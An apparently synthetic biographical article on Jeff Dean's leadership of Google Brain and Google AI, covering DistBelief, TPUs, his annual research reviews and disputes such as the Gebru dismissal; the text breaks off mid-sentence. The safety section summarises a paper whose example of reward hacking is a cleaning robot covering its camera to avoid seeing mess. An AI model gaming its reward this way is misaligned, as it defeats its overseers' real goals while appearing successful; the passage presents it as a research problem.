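# Jeff Dean's leadership of Google Brain and Google AI, 2011–2023

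## From part-time collaborator to head of Google AI, 2011–2018

Jeff Dean is an American computer scientist who joined Google in mid-1999, when the company had about 25 employees. He co-wrote MapReduce, a system for spreading a large data-processing job over many ordinary machines, and Bigtable, a storage system that sits underneath dozens of Google's products. From about 2012 he led Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team, and from 2018 to 2023 he ran the larger research division, Google AI. His posts, in order:

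- **1999:** joins Google as an engineer.
- **2011:** gives part of his working week to a neural-network project that becomes Google Brain.
- **About 2012:** takes over the running of Brain, at first without a title to match.
- **April 2018:** becomes head of Google AI and keeps Brain.
- **April 2023:** becomes chief scientist, as Google merges Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014.

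Dean first encountered neural networks as an undergraduate at the University of Minnesota. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections by small amounts until the output is right more often. Each adjustable strength is a parameter, and a network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Training takes processor time, or compute, and bigger networks need more of it.

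In his 1990 honours thesis, Dean tried two ways of splitting the training of a neural network among the 32 processors of a parallel computer. One gave every processor a copy of the whole network and its own batch of examples, and the other gave each processor a different piece of the network. Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he had thought 32 processors would be enough to train "really awesome" networks, but they fell short by a factor of about a million.

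### The founding of Google Brain

He then left the subject alone for some twenty years. In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a report for The New York Times Magazine, Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2016) dates Dean's return to early 2011, when Dean ran into Andrew Ng in one of Google's shared kitchens. Ng, a Stanford professor who was consulting for the company, told him about Project Marvin, a neural-network effort that Ng had recently helped set up with money from X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Dean gave it his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google employees spend outside their main job. He soon suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, and in late spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, arrived as the first intern. By then some of the engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

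Accounts differ on who founded Google Brain. *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Google Brain* (2025), from X's own interview series, The Moonshot Podcast, calls Ng "the founder of Google Brain". Dean writes in *Jeff Dean*, the biography on Google's research site, that he "co-founded" it. Giacaglia's *Google Brain*, a chapter of a popular history of AI, names Dean, Corrado and Ng together. If Lewis-Kraus has the order of events right, these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ng had a project running before Dean heard of it, and the very large networks that made Brain famous came after Dean joined.

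The date is less certain. In a 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that he started on neural networks at Google in "late 2011". That is hard to reconcile with a December 2011 paper, which he co-authored, about a network that the team had already trained on a thousand machines. Early or mid-2011 seems more likely, though he may have meant when the work began to take up most of his time.

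In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that most neural networks of the time had between 1 and 10 million connections, and that they suspected much larger ones would be significantly more accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had worked on neural networks since the late 1960s, told Lewis-Kraus that people on his side had long insisted a really big network would work, but that this "wasn't a very persuasive argument" while they had too little computer power and data to try. Google had plenty of both, but it still needed software that could train a single network across thousands of machines. Dean had spent his career building large distributed systems.

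### DistBelief

The team named that software DistBelief. It combined the two methods of Dean's thesis and ran on large numbers of ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, or GPUs. GPUs trained modest networks quickly, but Dean, Corrado and colleagues noted in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012) that a GPU then typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. Researchers often shrank their data or their models to fit.

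It first splits one network across several machines, each holding some of the units and their parameters. Machines send each other results only where a connection crosses between them. This suits image networks in which each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. Networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer gain much less. The team's speech network, with 42 million parameters, ran 2.2 times faster on 8 machines than on one, but adding more machines slowed it down because the extra communication took more time than the added computing power saved. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one.

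Going through a huge data set one batch at a time would still take too long, so DistBelief runs several copies of the divided network at once, each on a different share of the data. To keep the copies in step, it stores one official set of parameters on a "parameter server", which is really many machines with a slice of the parameters each. A copy fetches the current parameters and runs a small batch of examples. It then computes the gradient, meaning how the error on that batch changes as each parameter changes, and sends it back. The server takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

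w′ = w − ηΔw

Here w is the old value of a parameter, Δw its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The copies never wait for one another. By the time one returns its gradient, the others have usually changed the parameters, so the gradient is slightly out of date. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was "little theoretical grounding" for doing this with neural networks, but reported that it worked remarkably well. To make training more stable, they trained a single copy alone for about ten hours before starting the rest, and gave each parameter its own learning rate, a constant divided by the square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients so far. Because the copies didn't wait for one another, a slow or broken machine held up only one copy instead of the whole run, which matters a good deal when a run uses thousands of machines.

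With enough machines, the speech network reached the accuracy of a GPU-trained one in less than a tenth of the time. The team measured training time "regardless of resource requirements", so the result shows how fast the method was for a company with processors to spare, but doesn't show that it used computing resources efficiently. In the abstract on the conference's site, DistBelief trains a network 100 times larger than any in the literature, while the figure in the paper's own abstract is 30 times. The figures probably differ because they use different comparisons, since Dean's biography gives sizes from 10 million to 50 million parameters for the largest earlier networks.

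Hundreds of projects inside Google later used DistBelief, according to Dean. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), an outside review, credits it with bringing the parameter server to deep learning, but notes that it could not spread training over many GPUs and that newer systems had long surpassed it.

### The cat experiment

DistBelief's best-known product was a network that responded to cats. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect something as abstract as a face from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels. They trained a network with 1 billion parameters to compress each picture and rebuild it, reducing the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Each copy of the network took up 169 machines, and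 the team ran five copies for three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

Afterwards the researchers tested single units against labelled pictures. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, and the best unit for cats reached 74.8 percent. Answering "no" every time would have scored 64.8 percent on either test, so the cat result was real, but the detector was rather weak. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training set, accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 percent, no better than a simple filter, which is good evidence that the network had learned to detect faces from the videos. Dean told reporters that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", a remark that HEXUS reported and that added greatly to Brain's fame.

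The result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mattered more to other researchers. Le and colleagues added a labelled training stage and tested the network on sorting pictures into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8 percent right, against 9.3 percent for the best earlier system, a relative gain of 70 percent. Dean and Ng attributed the gain to the vast supply of unlabelled data, but in the paper's control run the same network scored 13.6 percent without any unlabelled training. So about two thirds of the improvement came from the network and its labelled training, and about one third from the unlabelled pictures. This fits Dean's bet on scale better than the idea of a machine teaching itself, although the network also differed from its predecessor in design, and the experiment can't separate the effect of design from that of size.

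### The estimate behind the TPU

When Brain's speech team replaced part of Google's old speech recognition system with a neural network, it got the best quality improvement anyone had seen in 20 years, according to Lewis-Kraus. This created a budget problem, because Google would have to run the new network every time someone spoke to a phone. Dean estimated how much computing power that would take.

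Dean's estimate multiplied the number of people who would talk to Google by how long each would talk per day and how much compute a minute of speech needs. He assumed three minutes a day and, as he later told Google Cloud, "hundreds of millions of people". If 200 million people used the feature, for example, they would produce 600 million minutes of speech a day. Dividing by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives an average of about 417,000 people talking at once, with more at busy hours. For each of them, a processor has to run the network repeatedly on short, successive slices of audio. Dean concluded that on ordinary processors this one feature would use about as much compute as Google had deployed for everything, so the company would have to double its computers.

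Accounts of the result differ slightly. Lewis-Kraus has "double or triple", while Google's slides for a chip conference, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, date the exercise to 2013 and give two to three times the whole fleet. In his 2019 paper, *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean wrote that this rough calculation rested on "bold-but-still-plausible" assumptions that people would use speech recognition far more once it worked better. He added that even if Google could afford the machines, it would first have to pour concrete and sign wind-power contracts, and that speech was only one of the uses he had in mind.

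Dean took the case to Google's executives in two slides. The solution was a new chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which does the multiplications inside a neural network quickly and with deliberately low precision. The low precision was a gamble, because when the team started on the first TPU, Dean told Patel, they "weren't even quite sure" that a network would still work with numbers cut to eight bits. They had some early evidence that it would, and they built the whole chip around that idea.

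Dean identified the need for the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and pushed for the project. A large hardware group designed the chip, and he is one of more than 70 authors on the paper about it, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017). When Google Cloud announced the chip, it wrote that TPUs had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year and did about ten times as much work per watt. Dean's biography gives a figure of 30 to 80 times, compared with the processors and GPUs of the day, and both figures come from Google.

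### From ten people to a hundred

Brain moved from X to Google's research organisation in late 2012, according to X's project page, *Brain*. It had fewer than ten people. Ng left around then, and Dean became the leader in practice, though no formal appointment marks the date. In May 2013, the computing society ACM (2013) still listed him as a Google Fellow in the Systems Infrastructure Group, and in late 2016 Lewis-Kraus still called him Brain's "de facto head".

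Much of the early hiring came through personal contact. Hinton came in 2012, planning to stay three months, and Google had to take him on as an intern for contractual reasons. A few months later, he and two of his students made surprisingly large gains in the ImageNet recognition contest, and Google made all three an offer, which they accepted. Noam Shazeer, an engineer who had left Google, came back for lunch that year and happened to sit near Dean and the Brain team. Dean told him he should think about neural networks, and Shazeer rejoined the company.

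By 2016 Brain had about 100 members. It took in interns, as well as residents who came to learn research on the job, and ran classes to train engineers from other departments. It rationed compute among its researchers by quota. Each year from early 2017, Dean published a review of the previous year's research.

TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief, is a software library for building and training neural networks on many kinds of machine. It extended Brain's influence well beyond its own staff. Dean was one of its main designers and argued that Google should give it away. The company released the code in 2015, and Dean says the library has millions of users.

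Lewis-Kraus followed Google Translate's conversion to neural networks from inside, and his account is the fullest record of how Dean managed a project. The old system translated a sentence phrase by phrase from statistical tables. In 2014 Le and two colleagues showed that a neural network could translate whole sentences, though theirs struggled with sentences longer than about seven words. Mike Schuster, a Brain scientist, took up the problem, and in autumn 2015 Dean assigned him two engineers. They needed two months just to reproduce Le's results in TensorFlow.

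At a staff lunch in February 2016, Dean and Corrado proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, that they replace his system with a neural one. Hughes guessed that it might take three years. Dean answered that the teams could finish by the end of 2016 "if we put our minds to it". A month later, the two systems were compared on translation from English to French. The neural system scored seven points higher on the standard measure, on which engineers considered a one-point gain very good. Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

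The remaining problem was speed. In February the system had taken ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. By May the team had concluded that only TPUs could make the service fast enough, so one of the engineers pleaded with Dean for some, and he had them set aside. The TPUs didn't work properly at first, and another engineer spent two months working with a hardware specialist to find out why. In November Google switched translation between English and eight other languages to the new system. The service had more than 500 million monthly users.

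Turning the prototype into a product took about nine months, not counting the research that came before. The Chinese company Baidu published a similar system with similar results that June. Dean set the deadline and supplied people and chips. Schuster ran the technical work, and Hughes took the risk of shutting down a product that his engineers had spent ten years on.

### April 2018

Until 2018, Dean ran one team inside a research organisation that someone else headed. John Giannandrea oversaw both search and AI at Google, and on 2 April Engadget reported that the company was splitting his job. Ben Gomes, a veteran search engineer, took over search, while Dean took over AI and kept Brain. According to the first reports, Giannandrea would stay at Google in a more technical role, but within a day or so it emerged that he was leaving to run Apple's AI work, as Search Engine Land explained in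 an updated article, *Google’s Ben Gomes expands role to head all of search*.

The change made Dean responsible for far more than deep learning. Lewis-Kraus had put Google's whole research organisation at roughly a thousand people in early 2016, about ten times the size of Brain. Khipu's later biography, *Jeff Dean*, describes him as senior vice president of Google AI and Health, in charge of the company's research and healthcare teams.

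The move left DeepMind outside Dean's authority, although Engadget wrote that it put "all of Google's AI initiatives under one banner". The London laboratory kept its own researchers and, as Dean recalled to Latent Space, went on to build its own large models with its own share of Google's compute while Brain built others.

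## Dean's annual retrospectives on the research, 2016–2023

Dean's promotion broadened the scope of his annual reviews. The first two cover only the Brain team. The 2018 review, which Google (2019) published nine months after he took over Google AI, covers the company's whole research division.

| Year covered | Published | Signed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12 January 2017 | Dean | Google Brain |
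| 2017 | January 2018, in two parts | Dean | Google Brain |
| 2018 | 15 January 2019 | Dean | All of Google Research |
| 2019 | 9 January 2020 | Dean | All of Google Research |
| 2020 | 12 January 2021 | Dean | All of Google Research |
| 2021 | 11 January 2022 | Dean | Five themes from Google Research |
| 2022 | From 18 January 2023 | Dean, then other research leaders | A series on 12 topics |
| 2023 | 22 December 2023 | Dean, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika | Google Research and Google DeepMind |

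Dean (2020), in *Google Research*, called the first two reviews "more narrowly focused". Later reviews also covered quantum computing, phone cameras, advertising auctions and the theory of algorithms. DeepMind became a full partner only in the last review, *2023*, in which Dean, Hassabis and Manyika (2023) covered the year of the merger. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, and Manyika was a Google senior vice president.

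By then the reviews had long been group work. Dean (2021), in *Google Research*, thanked 50 colleagues by name for comments and drafting parts of the text, so he may not have written any given sentence about, say, robotics. The choice of subjects and the forecasts, some in the first person, are better evidence of what he thought.

### An early review and a late one

Dean (2017) reviewed the team's 2016 work under nine headings in *The Google Brain Team*, beginning with publications. He called papers at top conferences one important way of judging the team's research, and counted 27 at the three leading machine learning conferences. He reported that the new Google Translate had closed the gap between the old system and human translators by "up to 85%" for some pairs of languages, but gave no average. He also described robots that made about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects, and wrote that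 the team's 27 residents, chosen from more than 2,200 applicants, had helped write 21 papers in seven months.

The 2021 review runs to more than 8,000 words. A blogger called it a "marketing document" in ArnoldIT's *Google Identifies Smart Software Trends* (2022). Dean (2022) explained in *Google Research* that he had tried to be comprehensive in earlier years but now found it more interesting to follow a few themes. He began with the growth of language models, from 11 billion parameters to more than a trillion in a couple of years, and included OpenAI's GPT-3 among his examples. Near the end, he reported more than 750 papers and $59 million in funding for research outside the company. In 2017 he had mostly reported what a team had done, but by 2022 he was choosing results to support an argument about where the field was going.

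Brain's papers at the same three conferences rose from 27 in 2016 to more than 60 in 2017, and Google (2018) put the team's total for 2017 at 140. SF Magazine's *Google's Own AI Scorecard for 2018* gives a total of more than 600 for 2018, but the increase is mainly because that count covers the whole division rather than Brain alone.

### One model for many tasks

The most persistent idea in the reviews is a single model that can do many jobs. In 2017 it was still in pieces. Google (2018) listed models that learned from sound, pictures and text together, software that designed neural networks automatically, and the "sparsely-gated" mixture of experts. A mixture of experts is a network with many sub-networks, the experts, and a small gate that decides which of them should handle each input x. Its output is

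y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The gate sets most of the weights to zero, and the computer skips those experts. So the network can have a huge number of parameters while each input needs only a modest amount of compute.

In the 2020 review, Dean gave the example of GShard, a translation model with up to 600 billion parameters that handled 100 languages and did better than separate 400-million-parameter models for each language. The gains were largest for languages with little written material, presumably because the model could reuse what it had learned from other languages. Training such large sparse models took roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the compute needed to train a large model that uses all its parameters for every input.

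Dean had set out the goal a year earlier. He wrote that Google was still mostly training a separate model for each task, and asked how to build systems "that can handle millions of tasks" and learn new ones from little data. In 2021 he began publicly calling the effort Pathways. In his 2021 review, he described it more fully as one model that would take in text, images, speech and other data, solve "thousands or millions of tasks", and activate only the parts needed for a given task.

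The forecast held up well on its main point. A year later, in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Dean (2023) pointed to PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that translated text and wrote code without specific training for either. Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical papers, scored 50.3 percent on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best earlier published result was 6.9 percent.

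Other parts of the plan took longer. Google still used separate models to generate images (Imagen and Parti) and audio (AudioLM). Dean still described models that activate only the necessary pathways as part of "the next generation". In December 2023, Google released Gemini, which it had built from the start to handle several kinds of data.

Dean linked all this to more efficient computing. In the 2021 review he wrote that training a language model to the same accuracy could now use about 100 times less energy and emit about 650 times less carbon dioxide. He was comparing against an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, trained on older graphics chips in an average American data centre. The remaining factor of 6.5 in emissions must come from cleaner electricity. These figures compare models of equal accuracy, but the largest models were growing fast, so total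 energy use could still rise.

In a 2022 essay for the journal Daedalus, *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean wrote that two main reasons for the field's progress were specialised chips and open-source software, both of which his teams had worked on.

### Science and health

Dean's coverage of health began with a single example in the 2016 review. He described a system that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, about as well as board-certified ophthalmologists. He wrote that more than 400 million people were at risk of blindness if nobody caught the early symptoms, and that many countries had too few specialists to screen them.

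Dean reported on that project's progress in later reviews. By the end of 2018, retinal specialists had agreed on better labels for the training images, and the new model performed as well as specialists. Ophthalmologists working with the model made more accurate decisions than either did alone, and more than 10 sites were using it, including hospitals in India and Thailand. Despite the quick success of the research, clinical use spread slowly. By the 2021 review, the programme had helped to screen "tens of thousands" of patients in four countries. Even 100,000 patients would be only about one in 4,000 of the people Dean had counted as at risk.

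Flood warnings spread faster, covering more than 200 million people in India and Bangladesh in the 2020 review and 360 million a year later, when Google sent more than 115 million notifications to phones. Dean didn't estimate how many people acted on a warning or how much harm they avoided.

In January 2023, Dean reported that a medical language model had correctly answered 67.6 percent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, over 17 percent better than earlier systems. But he added that it was "still short" of clinicians' abilities.

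In January 2019 Google said quantum computing was "on the cusp" of solving a problem that no ordinary computer could, and by its own account the forecast came true within the year. A year later Dean reported that the company's quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the fastest classical computer 10,000 years. He left out that researchers at IBM had disputed the estimate and put it at two and a half days.

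### Safety, fairness and privacy

In the 2016 review safety and fairness share a heading. Under it Dean introduced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Brain researchers wrote with colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and said it outlined areas in need of "real and foundational research". The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that a learning system does because its designers gave it a poor goal or trained it badly. Its running example is a cleaning robot, and it sets out five problems:

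- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because its goal covers only the dirt.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess covers its camera.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every action, so the robot has to behave well with feedback on only a few of them.
- Safe exploration: the robot has to try new things without, say, putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
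- Distributional shift: a robot that learned to clean offices may be confidently wrong in a factory.

Dean then moved on to privacy and fairness, where the team had results of its own. Its privacy work used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. Its fairness work included a method for adjusting a finished predictor to give "equality of opportunity". For a loan, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group:

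P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a

Here Y = 1 means that the person would repay the loan, Ŷ = 1 means that the system approves it, and A is the person's group. The definition is narrow, as Dean acknowledged when he wrote of "one particular formal notion of discrimination".

Some of the five safety problems reappear in later reviews as ordinary research topics. The 2019 review covers poorly specified rewards, the 2020 review covers robots that can recover from mistakes while exploring, and the 2021 review covers distributional shift. Scalable oversight has no obvious counterpart, although it matters a great deal once a model produces more text than people can check.

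The subject's heading also changed, first to ethics and then to responsible AI. The 2018 and 2019 reviews open with the subject. Google had published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protests over military work that the 2018 review doesn't mention. Responsible AI comes sixth in the 2020 review and falls within the last of the five trends in the 2021 review. The 2020 section is still one of that review's longest, so position is a poor measure of effort. It includes a framework for fairness in India, where Western assumptions about data and institutions may not hold. It also reports the unwelcome findings that attackers could extract training data from large language models and that thirteen published defences against deliberately misleading inputs didn't work.

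By January 2023, Dean had named misinformation, toxic text, and harmful or realistic fake images as dangers of generative models. He did not raise the loss of human control over AI. He left the detailed treatment to Marian Croak, who led Google's responsible AI research and published it six days later in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023). That month both of them also signed a company statement, *Why we focus on AI* (Manyika, Dean and colleagues, 2023), with Hassabis, Manyika and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that it was "critical that we collectively earn public trust" and promised to develop AI "boldly and responsibly". It is hard to tell Dean's own view of the risks from the company's in such documents.

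### Closed projects and missing disputes

The reviews are a good source for dates and for what Dean considered important each January, but a much weaker one for failures. In the 2020 review, he described how machine learning steered the balloons of Loon, an Alphabet company that supplied internet access from the stratosphere. Alphabet announced Loon's closure nine days later. The next review lists a balloon simulator among its datasets but doesn't mention the closure.

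Dean also picked Chrome's Privacy Sandbox, which included FLoC, a method of targeting ads at groups of people with similar browsing habits, as one of the best examples of privacy in Google's products. Google dropped FLoC in January 2022, after criticism from privacy advocates, and Dean didn't discuss it again in his post a year later.

The retrospectives also omit rivalry. A writer for SF Magazine took the 2018 review as a sign that "silos" were "noticeably absent" at Google, but Brain and DeepMind continued to build their large models separately. In January 2023, Dean wrote at length about conversation with computers but did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier.

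The omission most closely tied to Dean's own role concerns Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, who had left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on large language models. In his review about six weeks later, Dean did not name her or mention the dispute, though he thanked her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. He praised model cards, short public documents about how a model was made and how it behaves, and a study of the ethics of auditing facial recognition. Gebru co-wrote both papers. Dean rarely named individual authors in these posts, so her absence from those passages proves little.

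The first item in Dean's plans for 2021 was "promoting research integrity", with a promise that Google would provide "comprehensive, scientific views" on challenging topics. No earlier review included such a pledge, and only readers who had followed the news could have known why he made it.

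## Disputes over military work, the ethics team and a chip-design paper, 2018–2022

Dean took over Google AI in April 2018, during a staff protest over Google's supply of machine learning to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Within days, newspapers reported on a letter in which more than 3,000 employees told Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract predated Dean's promotion and belonged to Google Cloud, which he didn't run. Dean himself signed a public letter against lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, when he was chief scientist, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and Hassabis and Manyika publicly defended the change.

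### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The next dispute concerned a decision that Dean made himself. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together, under Samy Bengio, a senior director in Brain. In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Bloomberg counted five Google employees among its authors and two outsiders, one of them Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In the published version, Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made four main points:

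- Training ever larger models costs a great deal of energy and money, and the people whom climate change hurts first are often those who benefit least from the models.
- A huge data set isn't necessarily a diverse one. The text for OpenAI's GPT-2 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most American Reddit users were young men. Models absorb the biases in such text, and nobody can properly document a collection that large.
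- A language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. This is the "stochastic parrot" of the title. Because the output is fluent, readers take it to mean something.
- The race for size draws effort away from other research. Developers should weigh the costs before they build a model, and choose their data carefully.

Most of this drew on earlier work. ENN, a science news site, reported that Bender considered the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. One of Google's two main complaints was that the paper left out relevant research, which would be a real defect in a review of that kind.

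The other complaint was about timing. Dean wrote in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline. Google required two weeks for publication review, its internal check before a paper can be shared outside the company. The authors then submitted the paper without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Gebru wrote in an email to colleagues, which Platformer also published, that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers.

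In November, Gebru's manager's manager called her to a meeting at two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. According to NDTV, Gebru said she could instead remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and why. She wrote that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential" document, but that she wasn't allowed to know who had contributed to it. She sent a detailed written response and got another order to retract the paper.

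Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she asked for the exact feedback and the names of everyone he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Brain, had consulted, and said she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused. She also wrote to an internal list for women in Brain and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her.

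### Resignation or dismissal

Dean told staff the next day that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", and called the rejection a decision that "Megan and I ultimately made". He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without taking into account recent work to reduce it. He also wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

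Gebru said she had not resigned. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she said that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. Both accounts agree that she had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and that it refused them. But even in Dean's version she expected to agree on a date, and Google ended her employment at once, reportedly because it found her email to the list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google therefore chose the timing and manner of her exit, which "fired" describes better than "resigned" does.

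Members of Gebru's team answered Dean in a public post, writing that Google applied its publication policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". By their count, almost half of the papers sent for review were sent with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Brain researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If the team's count is right, late submission alone can't explain the order to withdraw the paper. But the count doesn't show how often Google rejected papers for their content, and Dean had written that reviewers sometimes found papers unsuitable.

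On 23 December Reuters reported that Google had that year introduced an additional review for "sensitive topics". It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or categorizing people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, and a manager had told the researchers behind one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The report made it harder to treat Gebru's case as an ordinary quality check. It also suggests that the pressure on critical papers went beyond her quarrel with her managers.

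### Apologies, departures and new rules

More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest by 4 December. On 9 December, Pichai apologised to staff for the doubts Gebru's departure had raised about their place at Google, and promised to review what had happened. He did not say the decision about the paper was wrong. A week later, Fortune (2020) reported that AI researchers had sent management a list of demands, including that Google remove Kacholia from their management chain because they had "lost trust in her".

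Google's answer came in February 2021, over two days. On Thursday the 18th, it put Marian Croak, an experienced Black engineering executive, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI, which took in the Ethical AI team. On Friday, Dean announced changes at the end of the internal investigation:

- Senior executives' performance reviews would take account of diversity goals.
- Google would have new procedures for sensitive departures and more staff working on keeping employees.
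- Researchers would get a clearer process for approving papers.

He also acknowledged that the company should have handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity. Neither the apology nor the new procedures settled whether she should have been able to publish. In 2023, Google limited what its AI researchers could publish.

That same Friday, Google fired Mitchell. The company said an investigation had found that she removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" from its networks (Fortune, 2021). Google had locked her account in January, after she reportedly used automated searches of her own messages to look for evidence about Gebru's treatment. The two descriptions could refer to the same act, and Google published no evidence that would let an outsider judge it. There is also no public record that Dean personally decided to dismiss her.

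The paper appeared at its conference on 10 March with four names on it instead of seven. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, with "The Aether" as her institution. In April Bengio resigned. He had publicly supported Gebru in December and lost the Ethical AI team in the February reorganisation, but his farewell message did not mention the dispute.

### The carbon estimate

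Later that month, Dean and eight co-authors published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021), which bears directly on his complaint about the environmental claims in "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" cites a widely quoted 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues that a Google project called the Evolved Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dean and his co-authors recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes, or 88 times less.

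The project was an architecture search, in which a computer trains thousands of candidate networks to find a better design. Strubell's group multiplied the number of chips by the number of training steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip-hour:

8 × 979,000,000 × 0.00028 × 0.2855 lb ≈ 626,000 lb, or 284 tonnes

The original estimate was calculated as if each candidate were a full-sized network. The Google team had searched with a smaller one, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and had given it an eighth as much data per step. Correcting both assumptions divides the estimate by about 18.7 and leaves 15.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a figure that still assumes ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre.

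The rest of the difference comes from the chips and data centre Google used for the search. Its TPUs did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the graphics chips in the estimate. Its Georgia data centre also used much less electricity for cooling and other overheads, though its power produced slightly more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than the average that Strubell's group had used. In the calculation for the actual search, 200 chips ran for 6.8 days at 208 watts each. With 10 percent added for overheads, that comes to about 7,500 kilowatt-hours, each producing 0.431 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

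Dean had a point about the content, because an important figure in the environmental argument was badly wrong. The search also had to be run only once, and later models could share its result. But the same study put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken figure, so correcting the search estimate doesn't make the emissions of large models negligible. Patterson and colleagues also wrote that Bender and Gebru "raise several legitimate issues", and thanked Strubell for her suggestions.

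The correction is much weaker evidence about whether the review was fair, because it appeared five months after the order to withdraw and Gebru could not have cited it. The Google team also admitted that the details needed for a correct estimate were "scattered in several subsections" of the original report. Authors normally fix an outdated number or a missing reference by revising the paper, and Gebru had asked for the information she would have needed to do so. A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, again including Dean, forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that emissions from training would fall, but only if the whole field adopted the best practices.

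### The chip-layout paper

The other long dispute over published research began before Gebru left. In April 2020 Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues, with Dean as a senior co-author, released a paper on laying out computer chips with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Nature* published a revised version in June 2021. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

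A chip contains large blocks, called macros, and a great many small cells. The program divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the macros one by one. A conventional method then arranges clusters of the small cells around them. Only at the end does the program receive a reward:

R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is an estimate of the total wire length, C measures how crowded the wiring is and D measures how tightly the parts are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much C and D count. The program receives only one score after a long series of moves, which gives it little to learn from. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still lists this weakness. Google addressed it with pre-training, in which the program first practised on 20 other chip blocks. The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of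 human experts on all key measures. The six hours did not include 48 hours of pre-training.

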